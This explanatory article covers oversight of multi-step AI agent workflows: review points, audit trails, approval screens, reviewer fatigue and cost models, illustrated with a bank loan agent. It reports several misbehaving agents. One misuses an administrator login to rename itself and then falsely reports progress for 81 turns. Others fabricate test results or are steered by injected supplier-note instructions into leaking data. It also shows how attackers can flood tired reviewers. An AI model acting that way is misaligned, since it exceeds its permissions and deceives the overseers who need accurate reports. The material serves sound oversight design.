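# Review points, audit trails and intervention points in AI workflows

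## Multi-step AI workflows and the three features used to oversee them

A multi-step AI workflow is a task that an AI system carries out in several linked steps, each using the results of earlier ones. Companies use them to fix software faults, answer customer complaints and process claims. The AI system is usually an agent, meaning an AI model (in most cases a large language model, or LLM) that chooses its own next steps and acts through software tools. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until the task is complete or it needs an answer from a person. For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip reads the amount and vendor from each one, assigns a category and files the claim. If the expense system then flags a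 hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the company's expense policy before it tries again.

Filing the claim is a tool call, a request by the agent that makes other software do something. The amounts the agent read off the photos are intermediate outputs, a term that covers anything one step produces and a later step uses, including plans and drafts. A chatbot user reads the answer and then decides what to do with it, but someone who hands a task to an agent may see only the end result, after the tool calls have already changed things.

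People who oversee a multi-step AI workflow rely on three features that its designers have to build in: review points, where the work waits for a decision; audit trails, which let an outsider reconstruct the run; and intervention points, which let people change, stop or undo what the agent does.

### A loan application, step by step

Suppose a bank gives its consumer loan applications to an agent. Each application goes through eight steps.

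| Step | What the agent does | What later steps use | Can the bank undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes in the application | The case file | Yes |
| 2 | Extracts data from pay slips, bank statements and other documents | Figures for income and debts | Yes, by extracting again |
| 3 | Queries a credit bureau | The credit report | Only in part: in many countries the query leaves a mark on the applicant's file |
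| 4 | Scores the applicant | The score | Yes |
| 5 | Drafts a decision | Approval or refusal, with reasons | Yes |
| 6 | Writes a letter | The text | Yes |
| 7 | Sends the letter | Confirmation of dispatch | No |
| 8 | Updates the customer record | The new entry | Yes, if the bank kept the old entry and no other system has acted on the new one |

Most of these steps happen inside the bank, and repeating one takes little more than computing time. Step 7 is harder to reverse because it sends a message to the applicant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that "a sent message stays sent". The bank can send a correction, but by then the applicant may have signed for a car or given up on a flat.

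Irreversible actions seem to be rare across agents in general. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, typically an email to a customer. An AI model judged each call separately, with little view of the systems around the agent. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where undoing a change is routine. The average is a poor guide for a bank that sends a letter at the end of every completed application.

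### Why a chain is harder to oversee than an answer

In step 2, the agent might misread a pay slip and mistake a yearly bonus for monthly income. The scoring software would then correctly calculate a score from the wrong income, and the draft decision would follow from that score. The letter would still be clear and polite, so a loan officer who read only the letter would have no way to notice the error.

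In failed runs, the error that causes the failure often occurs long before the failure is visible. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, that error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of all 95 runs, something in the run contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An AI model did the annotation, although it placed the error within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the cases that could be compared. The tasks were question answering and programming in closed test environments, and no people took part. A human reviewer might well do better than the agents did, but she would have to see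 the middle of the run.

A second difficulty is that agents act on things outside themselves. Wang and colleagues retell a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent used an administrator's login to rename its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and misdirecting the message, changed anything outside the agent. Those two actions caused the damage, and the 81 progress reports would not have led a supervisor to either of them.

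### The arithmetic of many steps

A simple calculation shows why good steps do not guarantee a good run. Suppose that a workflow has *N* steps, that each goes right with probability *p* whatever happened before, and that no later step repairs an earlier error. The chance that the whole run is right is then *p* multiplied by itself *N* times:

P(all steps right) = *p*^*N*

The loan workflow has eight steps if the agent reads one document, and twelve if it reads five. If each of the twelve steps is independently right 98% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98^12, or about 78%. More than one application in five would contain an error, although a spot check of any single step would find an error only one time in 50.

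In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find how long a task can get before the success rate drops to some level *s*. The limit is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the success rate per step. At 98% per step, the chance of a faultless run falls below one half at 35 steps. At 99%, it does so at 69 steps. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage, which explains why agents have become able to do much longer workflows, even though the formula makes long workflows look hopeless.

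Real steps are not independent, and the departures run in both directions.

A model's earlier errors in a conversation can make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named words turn by turn and asked for a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. The researchers then changed the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Bigger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering largely did not. Most capable agents now run on reasoning models, so this mechanism probably matters less than it did.

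Successes can also cluster. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks in simulated business software, and on each task alone. Multiplying the single-task success rates predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed, but 74.4% did, excluding two groups of chains that included many no model could pass. Part of the gap arises because a chain passed if its last task and the earlier results it depended on were correct, so mistakes in other tasks did not count. The rest is plausibly because a model that completes the early tasks in a chain tends to complete the later ones.

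*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It reports that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly, rather than decline smoothly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will derail. For the bank, 78% is therefore a rough planning figure that does not help find the applications that went wrong.

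The formula also leaves out repair, which oversight can provide. Wang and colleagues describe a simple model in which a run is clean, contaminated or permanently lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of returning to clean at each step, about 60% survive. The researchers chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. The agent makes new errors at the same rate per clean step in both versions, so the whole difference in survival comes from catching and fixing errors.

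### Review points, the audit trail and the intervention surface

A review point is a defined place where the workflow waits until a person or an automated check decides whether it may continue. In the loan workflow, the obvious place is between the draft decision and the letter, where a loan officer can review the draft and the figures behind it. An automated check after step 2 could also hold any case in which the extracted income does not match the deposits on the bank statement.

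The audit trail is a protected, ordered record that lets someone outside the run establish what happened, under which rules and on whose authority. For one loan, it would hold the documents as the agent received them, the figures the agent extracted, the bureau's report, the version of the scoring rules then in force, the officer's name and decision, and the letter as sent. It must meet a stricter standard than the logs engineers keep to check whether a system is running properly.

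An intervention point is a defined place and means for a person to change, stop or undo what the workflow does. The officer might correct the income figure and have the agent score the case again. An operations manager might hold all outgoing letters or restore yesterday's customer record. A workflow's intervention points together form its intervention surface. In the loan workflow, that surface shrinks sharply at step 7, because once a letter is in the post, the only remaining option is to send another.

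Buying or building one of these features does not give a bank the other two, though banks sometimes assume it does. Suppose an officer rejects a draft because the income looks wrong, the agent revises it, and a second officer approves the new version. If the log holds only the approval, an investigator six months later cannot tell whether the agent fixed the figure or only reworded the reasons. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap with an agent that sends a customer email. A policy check blocks the agent's first attempt, and a person approves a modified second one. Without a record of the first attempt, an auditor cannot distinguish ordinary work from a retry that got round the policy. The paper reports that current tools often record retries and approvals poorly or not at all.

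A good record is of little use to people who cannot act on it. For example, the log might show at ten in the morning that an applicant's income is listed as ten times their deposits, eight hours before the letters go out. If nobody on duty has the authority or the technical means to hold a letter, the bank cannot use that warning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as both monitoring a system and intervening in it, and warns against arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

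A stop button has the opposite weakness. An operator may be able to halt every run at once, but if the screen shows only "in progress", they can't tell when they should. The supervisor of the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner would have been in this position for 22 minutes.

These three features are much older than AI. Banks required a second signature on large payments long before they had computers, auditors have worked from ordered ledgers for centuries, and factory machines have emergency stops. Gaube and colleagues point to decades of research on how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. But a payment procedure or production line follows steps set in advance, while an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so designers have to place controls without knowing exactly which steps a run will take.

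### Before, during and after an action

Human review can come at three different times, and the word "oversight" often blurs them.

When a workflow needs approval before it acts, it waits until somebody agrees. The approval may cover one action or a whole plan. In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user reads, edits and approves the full plan at the start. Anthropic introduced this mode because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Approving a plan works well when the hard part is choosing a strategy. It would work less well for the loan workflow, because the plan is much the same for every applicant and the dangerous errors would be in figures produced after the officer approves it.

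In supervision during a run, the agent keeps working while a person watches and can step in. Anthropic's usage data suggest that people shift towards this as they gain experience. Newer users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they oversee the agent without becoming less attentive. That is plausible, though an interruption rate cannot show whether people interrupt at the right moments. A programmer watching one agent edit one program is also better placed to supervise than a bank clerk with forty applications open at once.

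Review afterwards uses the record of actions that have already taken effect. It cannot stop a letter from going out, but it can find patterns that don't show up in any single case, such as the agent misreading one employer's pay slips. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which developers or managers look across many cases and then retrain the system or change the procedure. It depends entirely on what the workflow stored at the time because, as Nian and colleagues point out, a later investigation cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

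Working systems combine the three features. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of teams that build and run agents, found that 74% relied on people to check outputs. At some of these organisations, the agent only suggests an action and an engineer carries it out. Others have an AI model rate its confidence in each response, then send the doubtful ones to experts and check a random sample of the rest. Wang and colleagues report that the same research found that 68% of systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The loan workflow would just fit within that limit. An officer would give approval before step 7, where a mistake becomes permanent, and the bank would later check a sample of the customer records, which it can still correct.

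## Choosing where a workflow stops for review

A loan officer cannot check everything the agent does, and most of it does not need checking, so the bank's designers have to choose which actions wait for review. They can start by listing every action with an effect outside the workflow and rating each by how reversible, harmful and uncertain it is. They can then sort the actions into those that are never allowed, those allowed without review, and those that need review, and place each review before the effect it should prevent.

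### Sorting the actions

Extraction, scoring and drafting come off the list because they change only the agent's own case file, which leaves the credit bureau query, the letter and the customer record. Designers should also list anything else the agent's tools would let it do, even if the procedure never calls for it. For example, an agent that can write to applicants can probably write to their employers too. Agents can take actions nobody planned for, as when one renamed itself Alex Turner.

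For the rating, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests considering whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people or systems, how confident the agent is that it has understood the request, what the action costs, and whether the agent has done it before in this setting. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, use only reversibility and impact, then apply rules in a fixed order. Rules that forbid actions come first, then rules that allow them, and anything left over goes to a person. This order prevents a broad permission from letting through a forbidden action, and it makes any action the designers did not foresee wait for a person's decision.

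For the loan workflow, the result might look like this.

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Harm if wrong | Uncertainty | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the bureau about the applicant | In part | Small | Low | Allowed |
| Query the bureau about anyone else | In part | Breach of privacy | High, as no application calls for it | Never allowed |
| Ask the applicant for a missing pay slip | No | Small | Low | Allowed |
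| Send an approval or refusal | No | Large | Depends on the figures from step 2 | Reviewed |
| Update the customer record | Yes, if the bank kept the old entry | Moderate | Low | Allowed, with notice to staff |
| Change the scoring rules | Yes, but not the letters already sent | Very large | High | Never allowed |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* would send the pay slip request to a person, because it requires approval for every irreversible action, including every email. That seems too strict for a bank. A mistaken request annoys an applicant, and an officer who approves hundreds of them has less attention left for refusals. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a middle option for the customer record. Between autonomous and approved actions it has a "notify" tier, in which the action goes ahead and the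 operator is notified.

People will disagree about the ratings. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), AI models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer each labelled the same 125 actions by coding agents. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real loan officers may agree more or less, but a bank should expect disagreement about the middle of its list and settle it before the agent starts work.

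The last step, placing the review, depends on who controls the tools. If the agent is only instructed to ask before sending a letter, the review happens only when the agent complies. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that a letter cannot be sent without approval. The review should also come after the text is final, because if the agent can still edit the letter, the applicant may receive a different version from the one the officer approved.

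### Stages, actions, plans and triggers

A fixed review point, such as the officer's review before step 7, stops every run at the same stage, so staff know what to expect and an auditor can easily check that the review took place. However, clear cases take up as much of the queue as doubtful ones.

Reviewing single actions suits agents that work in an unpredictable order. The stop is attached to the tool, here the one that sends letters, so it applies whatever steps the agent took first. However, the officer may see the action without the steps that led to it.

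An officer can also approve a whole plan and leave the agent to carry it out. This would suit a one-off job more than ordinary loans. If the agent had to correct 3,000 customer records after a software fault, choosing the wrong method would do more damage than any one bad correction. (How well people catch errors in plans and in single actions is a matter for the next section.)

Triggers stop only the runs that meet some condition, such as a loan above €20,000, low confidence reported by the agent, or an income that does not match the applicant's deposits. They save the most time, but a case that should set off a trigger and doesn't will go through without review. Relying on the agent's own confidence is therefore risky, because an agent that treats a yearly bonus as monthly income may still report high confidence in the figure. The bank's deposit records are a better basis because they do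 not depend on the agent's assessment of its own work.

A bank would probably combine these. It could release small approvals automatically if the income matches the deposits, and send all other approvals and every refusal to an officer to read.

### What one review is worth

Suppose an action has a probability *p* of causing harm, a reviewer catches a harmful action with probability *r*, the harm would cost *L*, and a review costs *c*. On average the review prevents *p* × *r* × *L* of harm, so it is worth doing when

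*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one loan letter in 100 contains an error that costs the bank and the applicant €5,000 between them, and an officer's review costs €10. If the officer catches half of these errors, each review prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × €5,000 = €25 of harm on average. If she catches one in ten, each review prevents only €5 of harm, which is less than it costs. Reviews break even at a catch rate of 20%, so the bank only needs to know whether its catch rate, *r*, is safely above 20%.

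Here *p* is the chance of a harmful letter, which is much lower than the chance of any error in the run. The earlier estimate that 22% of applications contain an error includes many errors that would not change the decision. The cost *c* should include the officer's time, the delay to good letters, and the harm when reviewers sometimes stop good letters by mistake.

The rule favours cheap automated checks. Software that compares the extracted income with the deposits might catch only one harmful letter in ten, but at five cents a case it would still be worth running if it prevents an average of €5 of harm per case.

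Researchers have long used comparisons of this kind to decide when a machine should involve a person. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and can either try a repair based on its own diagnosis or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 7.0 units and asking 5.4, so it should ask. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, acting has an expected cost of 3.0 and asking 4.8, so it should act. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of the question itself. When a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 82% reliable. At 6 units the threshold is 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

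A bank may also have a quality target for all its letters together. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives the smallest share of outputs that people must review to meet one. If the agent gets a share *q* right, and reviewers check a share *k* and fix a share *r* of the errors they encounter, the share right at the end is

*q* + *k* × *r* × (1 − *q*)

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, the target is 80% and reviewers catch 65% of errors, so they have to check at least 85% of the outputs. In the loan workflow, if 78% of applications are free of errors and officers catch half of the rest, reviewing every application would raise that to only 89%. To reach 95%, the bank would need a better agent or better reviews. The formula is based on reviewing typical cases, so a bank that can pick out the doubtful ones would need to review fewer.

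Azevedo also warns that *p* is easy to misestimate. If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished letters will be right. A manager who looks only at those letters will think the agent is about 35% more accurate than it is, and may decide that it no longer needs the reviewer. The bank should count errors in the drafts, before officers correct them.

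### When more reviews catch fewer errors

So far *r* has been fixed, but the officer's hundredth letter of the day probably gets less attention than her fifth. This decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who scrutinize less and less until they approve by reflex, and warns that this can continue unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

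Turan puts the decline into a simple model. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

The reviewer catches everything in the first *C* reviews, then the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%, where it stays. If *C* is 25, the officer catches everything up to the 25th letter, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. With the loan figures above, 20% is the break-even point, so from the 65th letter the bank gains nothing by asking her to review.

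Turan ran the model on the 125 coding actions, 83 of which he himself had labelled as needing approval or an outright block. An automated checker, which could allow, block or escalate an action before it ran, gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if either the checker or the tired reviewer allowed it. Turan then varied the threshold to find which escalation rate let the least danger through.

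| Reviews before fatigue begins (*C*) | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if a person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The best policy was to escalate almost all of these actions if the reviewer was perfect and never tired. Once the reviewer could tire, reviewing about two-thirds of the actions was better than reviewing all of them.

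As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. He did not measure any people. The high failure rates also reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions. The result also requires a checker that can at least roughly tell risky actions from safe ones. If the checker escalated actions at random, more reviews would always catch more dangerous actions, because even the exhausted reviewer in the model catches one in five. Extra reviews do harm when they use up the reviewer's attention on safe actions before the dangerous ones arrive.

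Suppose the bank sends 100 letters a day. Twenty come from complicated applications and each have a 4% chance of containing a harmful error, while the other 80 each have a 0.25% chance. On average, one letter a day is harmful. With *C* at 25, an officer who reads all 100 in order of arrival catches about 56% of the harmful ones, for €1,000 in review costs. If she reads only the 20 from complicated applications, she catches 80% for €200. To do this, the bank has to know which applications are complicated, which will sometimes be difficult.

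An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When Turan's checker escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster with a forged pay slip could try this on a bank by first submitting dozens of routine applications.

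Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The reviewers in that paper, also simulated, improve as they warm up and then decline. Its system counts the cases each reviewer has handled and uses that count in deciding who gets the next one. On image-labelling tasks, it was more accurate than systems that assume constant human performance. A bank could draw its own curve by recording how an officer's catch rate changes over a shift, and until somebody does, the value of *C* is a guess.

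### Spacing reviews through a long run

Reviews also save work when they catch an error before later steps build on it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the review points that waste the least of a person's time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. When a result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo the rest.

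Their model turns this routine into an expected time. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. Then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose + correct + redo + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step *m* at which the first error could have happened, and *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. If the first error was at step *m*, the person knows that the steps up to *m* − 1 are right and continues from there. An algorithm works backwards from the last step, finding the best next review from each position. Unreliable steps need reviews close together, while a series of reliable steps can run without interruption.

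Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and cooking game tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with checking only at the end, the planned reviews cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. Early errors took about 29% less time to deal with and errors in the middle about 2% less, but late errors took 4.5% more.

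For the loan workflow, this supports a check straight after step 2, before the agent uses the extracted figures. That check doesn't replace the review before step 7. The only downside the model includes is time, and its one compulsory review comes after the final step, when the letter would already have been sent. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory reviews of high-stakes actions to future work. They also assume that every check succeeds, although people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials with the first eight participants.

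Timing reviews is harder when one officer oversees many runs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person and can either search for missing information or ask that person for it. It proves that no method of ranking each agent separately gives the best order in general, because answering one question delays all the others. In 864 artificial cases, the paper's coordinated policy cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. The paper studies questions rather than approvals, but a queue of loan drafts has the same problem. An urgent, doubtful refusal should not have to wait behind thirty routine approvals just because each of those runs stopped for review independently.

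### Harm from a combination of allowed actions

The sorting procedure rates one action at a time, so it can miss harms that come from a combination of actions. For example, the rules allow the loan agent to read a joint bank statement and to write to the applicant. If it does both, and the refusal letter explains that the applicant's partner has large gambling debts, the agent has disclosed private information. Turan describes a similar case in programming, where an agent reads a password, writes it to a file and publishes the file.

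Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied how an approval request could reveal such combinations. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, so a reviewer can recognise the violation only by connecting the request to earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden address, is visible in the request itself.

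One approval screen is organised around the consequences of an action. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action about to run. It then gives the combined effect in a single statement, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and this action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The information comes from software that tracks which files the agent made from which others, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own account.

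Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
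| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The last two screens did equally badly on violations that depended on a chain of several steps, with 7 of 30 approved. The volunteers' workload was also unlike a bank's, where harmful requests are rare and boredom is a bigger problem. In the cost rule, a better screen raises *r*, but it also raises *c*, since the consequence screen took twice as long as the short description.

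The tracking software was more effective when it could block actions itself. In tests without human reviewers, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 43.3% of malicious runs without the block and 5.0% with it. With the block, the agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, compared with 104 without it. These results depend on a nearly complete record of what the agent did. When the researchers removed part of the record and the software blocked any action it could not evaluate, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks.

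A bank can also limit combinations without detecting them. Huang and Zhou recommend nested limits on what an agent can reach and how much it can do, such as network restrictions and spending caps. For example, if the part of the workflow that writes letters receives only the decision and the approved reasons, it cannot disclose the partner's debts.

### Two systems with planned reviews

*pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a workflow that helps economists turn a research question into a theoretical model. It has eleven numbered stages and some extra ones, from refining the question to outlining the paper. Nine automated gates check for particular faults, such as a false factual premise or a gap in a proof. Each gate is a language model and can make the same mistakes as the agents it checks, so it is allowed to report problems but not to certify that the work is correct.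 When a gate finds a problem, the run pauses and the researcher decides whether to go back, override the gate, edit the work or stop.

Researchers also review every run at six scheduled points, with three more if they choose to include a numerical analysis. At the strictest point, the workflow cannot continue until the researcher chooses the equilibrium concept, which defines what counts as a stable outcome in the model. The researchers put the stop there because every later result depends on that choice, and changing it late would mean redoing nearly everything. An exaggerated interpretation is easy to correct at the end. Unlike in the loan letter case, nothing has been sent out when the workflow stops for this choice.

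Zhu and colleagues compared the gated workflow with an ordinary request to the same AI model on five tasks. Two evaluators, one human economist and one AI model, preferred the gated version in four. In the clearest success, the prompt wrongly described the American candy market as a monopoly. The ungated version accepted this, but a gate flagged it, and the researcher had the economic model rebuilt around two competing firms. In the task where the gated version lost, the gates flagged some risky assumptions, but serious errors remained and the output lacked institutional detail that the evaluators valued. The gated runs used 4.6 to 18 times as much of the researchers' AI usage allowance as the ungated runs. They also received more expert attention, so five tasks cannot show how much of the improvement came from the gates.

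The second system is at Zafin, which makes pricing software for banks. Zafin runs its coding agents through a platform where a person reviews each job when it comes in, when the agent has a plan and when it has a result. At each review, the person can send the work back. The agent can also stop to ask a question if something is unclear. Riskier jobs get more reviews.

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) reports on 49 feature requests in two of Zafin's products. People intervened an average of 2.9 times per request. Developers and their supervisors estimated that the platform saved 38% of the effort on one product, 76% on the other and 53% overall. All six authors work for Zafin, which built the platform, and the study had no comparison group working without it. The study also did not measure code quality. Three gates evidently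 fit into the company's daily work, but the study counted interventions but not the errors people caught, so it gives no value for *r*.

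## What reviewers are shown and how often they catch errors

Several other studies from 2026 did measure how often reviewers catch bad actions, with rates ranging from about one in seven to three in four. The rates differ partly because of the reviewers and their working conditions, and partly because of what the review screen has people approve, how much it shows them and which answers they can give.

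### The choices behind an approval screen

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 products stopped at some point to ask a person for approval. The survey breaks the design of such a stop into six choices. The last column below shows how the bank might make each one for its loan letters. (A sandbox is a closed-off area in which software can do only limited damage.)

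| Choice | Options in the surveyed systems | For the loan letter |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a batch of operations, a plan, a change to a file, wider access for the agent | The finished letter and the decision in it |
| How finely approval divides the work | By command, tool call, plan or session, or more finely for riskier actions | Letter by letter |
| What makes the workflow stop | Any action, a step outside the sandbox, a high risk score, a dangerous pattern, a user's rule, the agent's own doubt | Any refusal, and any approval that is large or fails the income check |
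| Which answers the person can give | Yes or no, sometimes remembered for next time; edit; comment | Approve, correct, send back with a reason, pass to a senior officer |
| How the system limits the number of requests | "Always allow", free rein inside a sandbox, screening by risk, one approval for a plan or session | Automatic release of small approvals that pass the income check |
| What the person sees | A bare question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a before-and-after comparison, an outline of the plan | The letter, with the figures and documents behind it |

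The choices affect one another, and the products in the survey often combined them badly. File edits came with before-and-after comparisons, and plans came with outlines. But single commands, which people have to approve most often, usually appeared as one line of code, and some products showed only a request to allow the action.

The most common way to reduce approval requests was an "always allow" button. It is also the riskiest in the long run, because every click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. Only two of the products let people narrow those permissions again.

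### Answers besides yes and no

If a letter is right except for one income figure, an officer who can only approve or reject it must either send it with the error or reject it and hope the agent works out why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an alternative in Amazon's Bedrock Agents service. Besides asking the user to confirm an action, the service can hand control to a person, who can change the details or add context before the action runs.

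In a chain of steps, correcting one output doesn't update the others. If the officer corrects only the income in the letter, the applicant gets a letter with the new income and the old score. Her correction should send the case back to step 4, so that the agent rescores it and drafts a new letter, which she then has to review.

A refusal can also apply to one action or to a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from agents, then surveyed 115. They recommend letting users indicate which kind of refusal they mean. If the officer rejects a letter because the agent counted a yearly bonus as monthly income, a plain "no" stops that letter but doesn't prevent the agent from making the same calculation for the next applicant from the same employer. She needs a way to reject the calculation,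 and someone at the bank needs to receive that answer and fix the extraction step.

It is just as easy to read too much into approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. For example, a bank shouldn't assume that an officer who has approved thirty letters in a row wants to stop reviewing them.

### Why the agent's summary is not enough

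An agent's own summary of its work is the easiest thing to put on a review screen, but there is good reason not to rely on it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents destroying or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the damage in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. If the loan officer reads in a summary that the agent checked the income against the pay slip, she still has to see the pay slip.

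Summaries might get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so agents learn to write more of them. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure it.

Showing reviewers the exact command means they don't have to rely on the agent's description, but a command can be as uninformative as a summary. In the file-damage reports, problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for the user to decide (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever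 code is in that file.

These counts cannot show how often review works, because people rarely publish reports of damage that a reviewer prevented, and the collection also includes 83 flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. The counts do show that review can fail because nobody looks or because the reviewer looks at the wrong thing.

### Showing the effects of an action

The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, so a reviewer cannot tell which it will be from the command alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes files that the computer can easily recreate, but in another, where the clean-up instructions are written differently, it deletes the source code and its whole history.

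Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in a sealed environment without network access. It lists the files the command changed, the passwords it read and the connections it attempted. An AI model reads that list and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. To test the system, the researchers wrote 102 dangerous tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a protected file. They paired each with a safe task that used the same request and command but ran a harmless tool.

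| What the AI reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0% |

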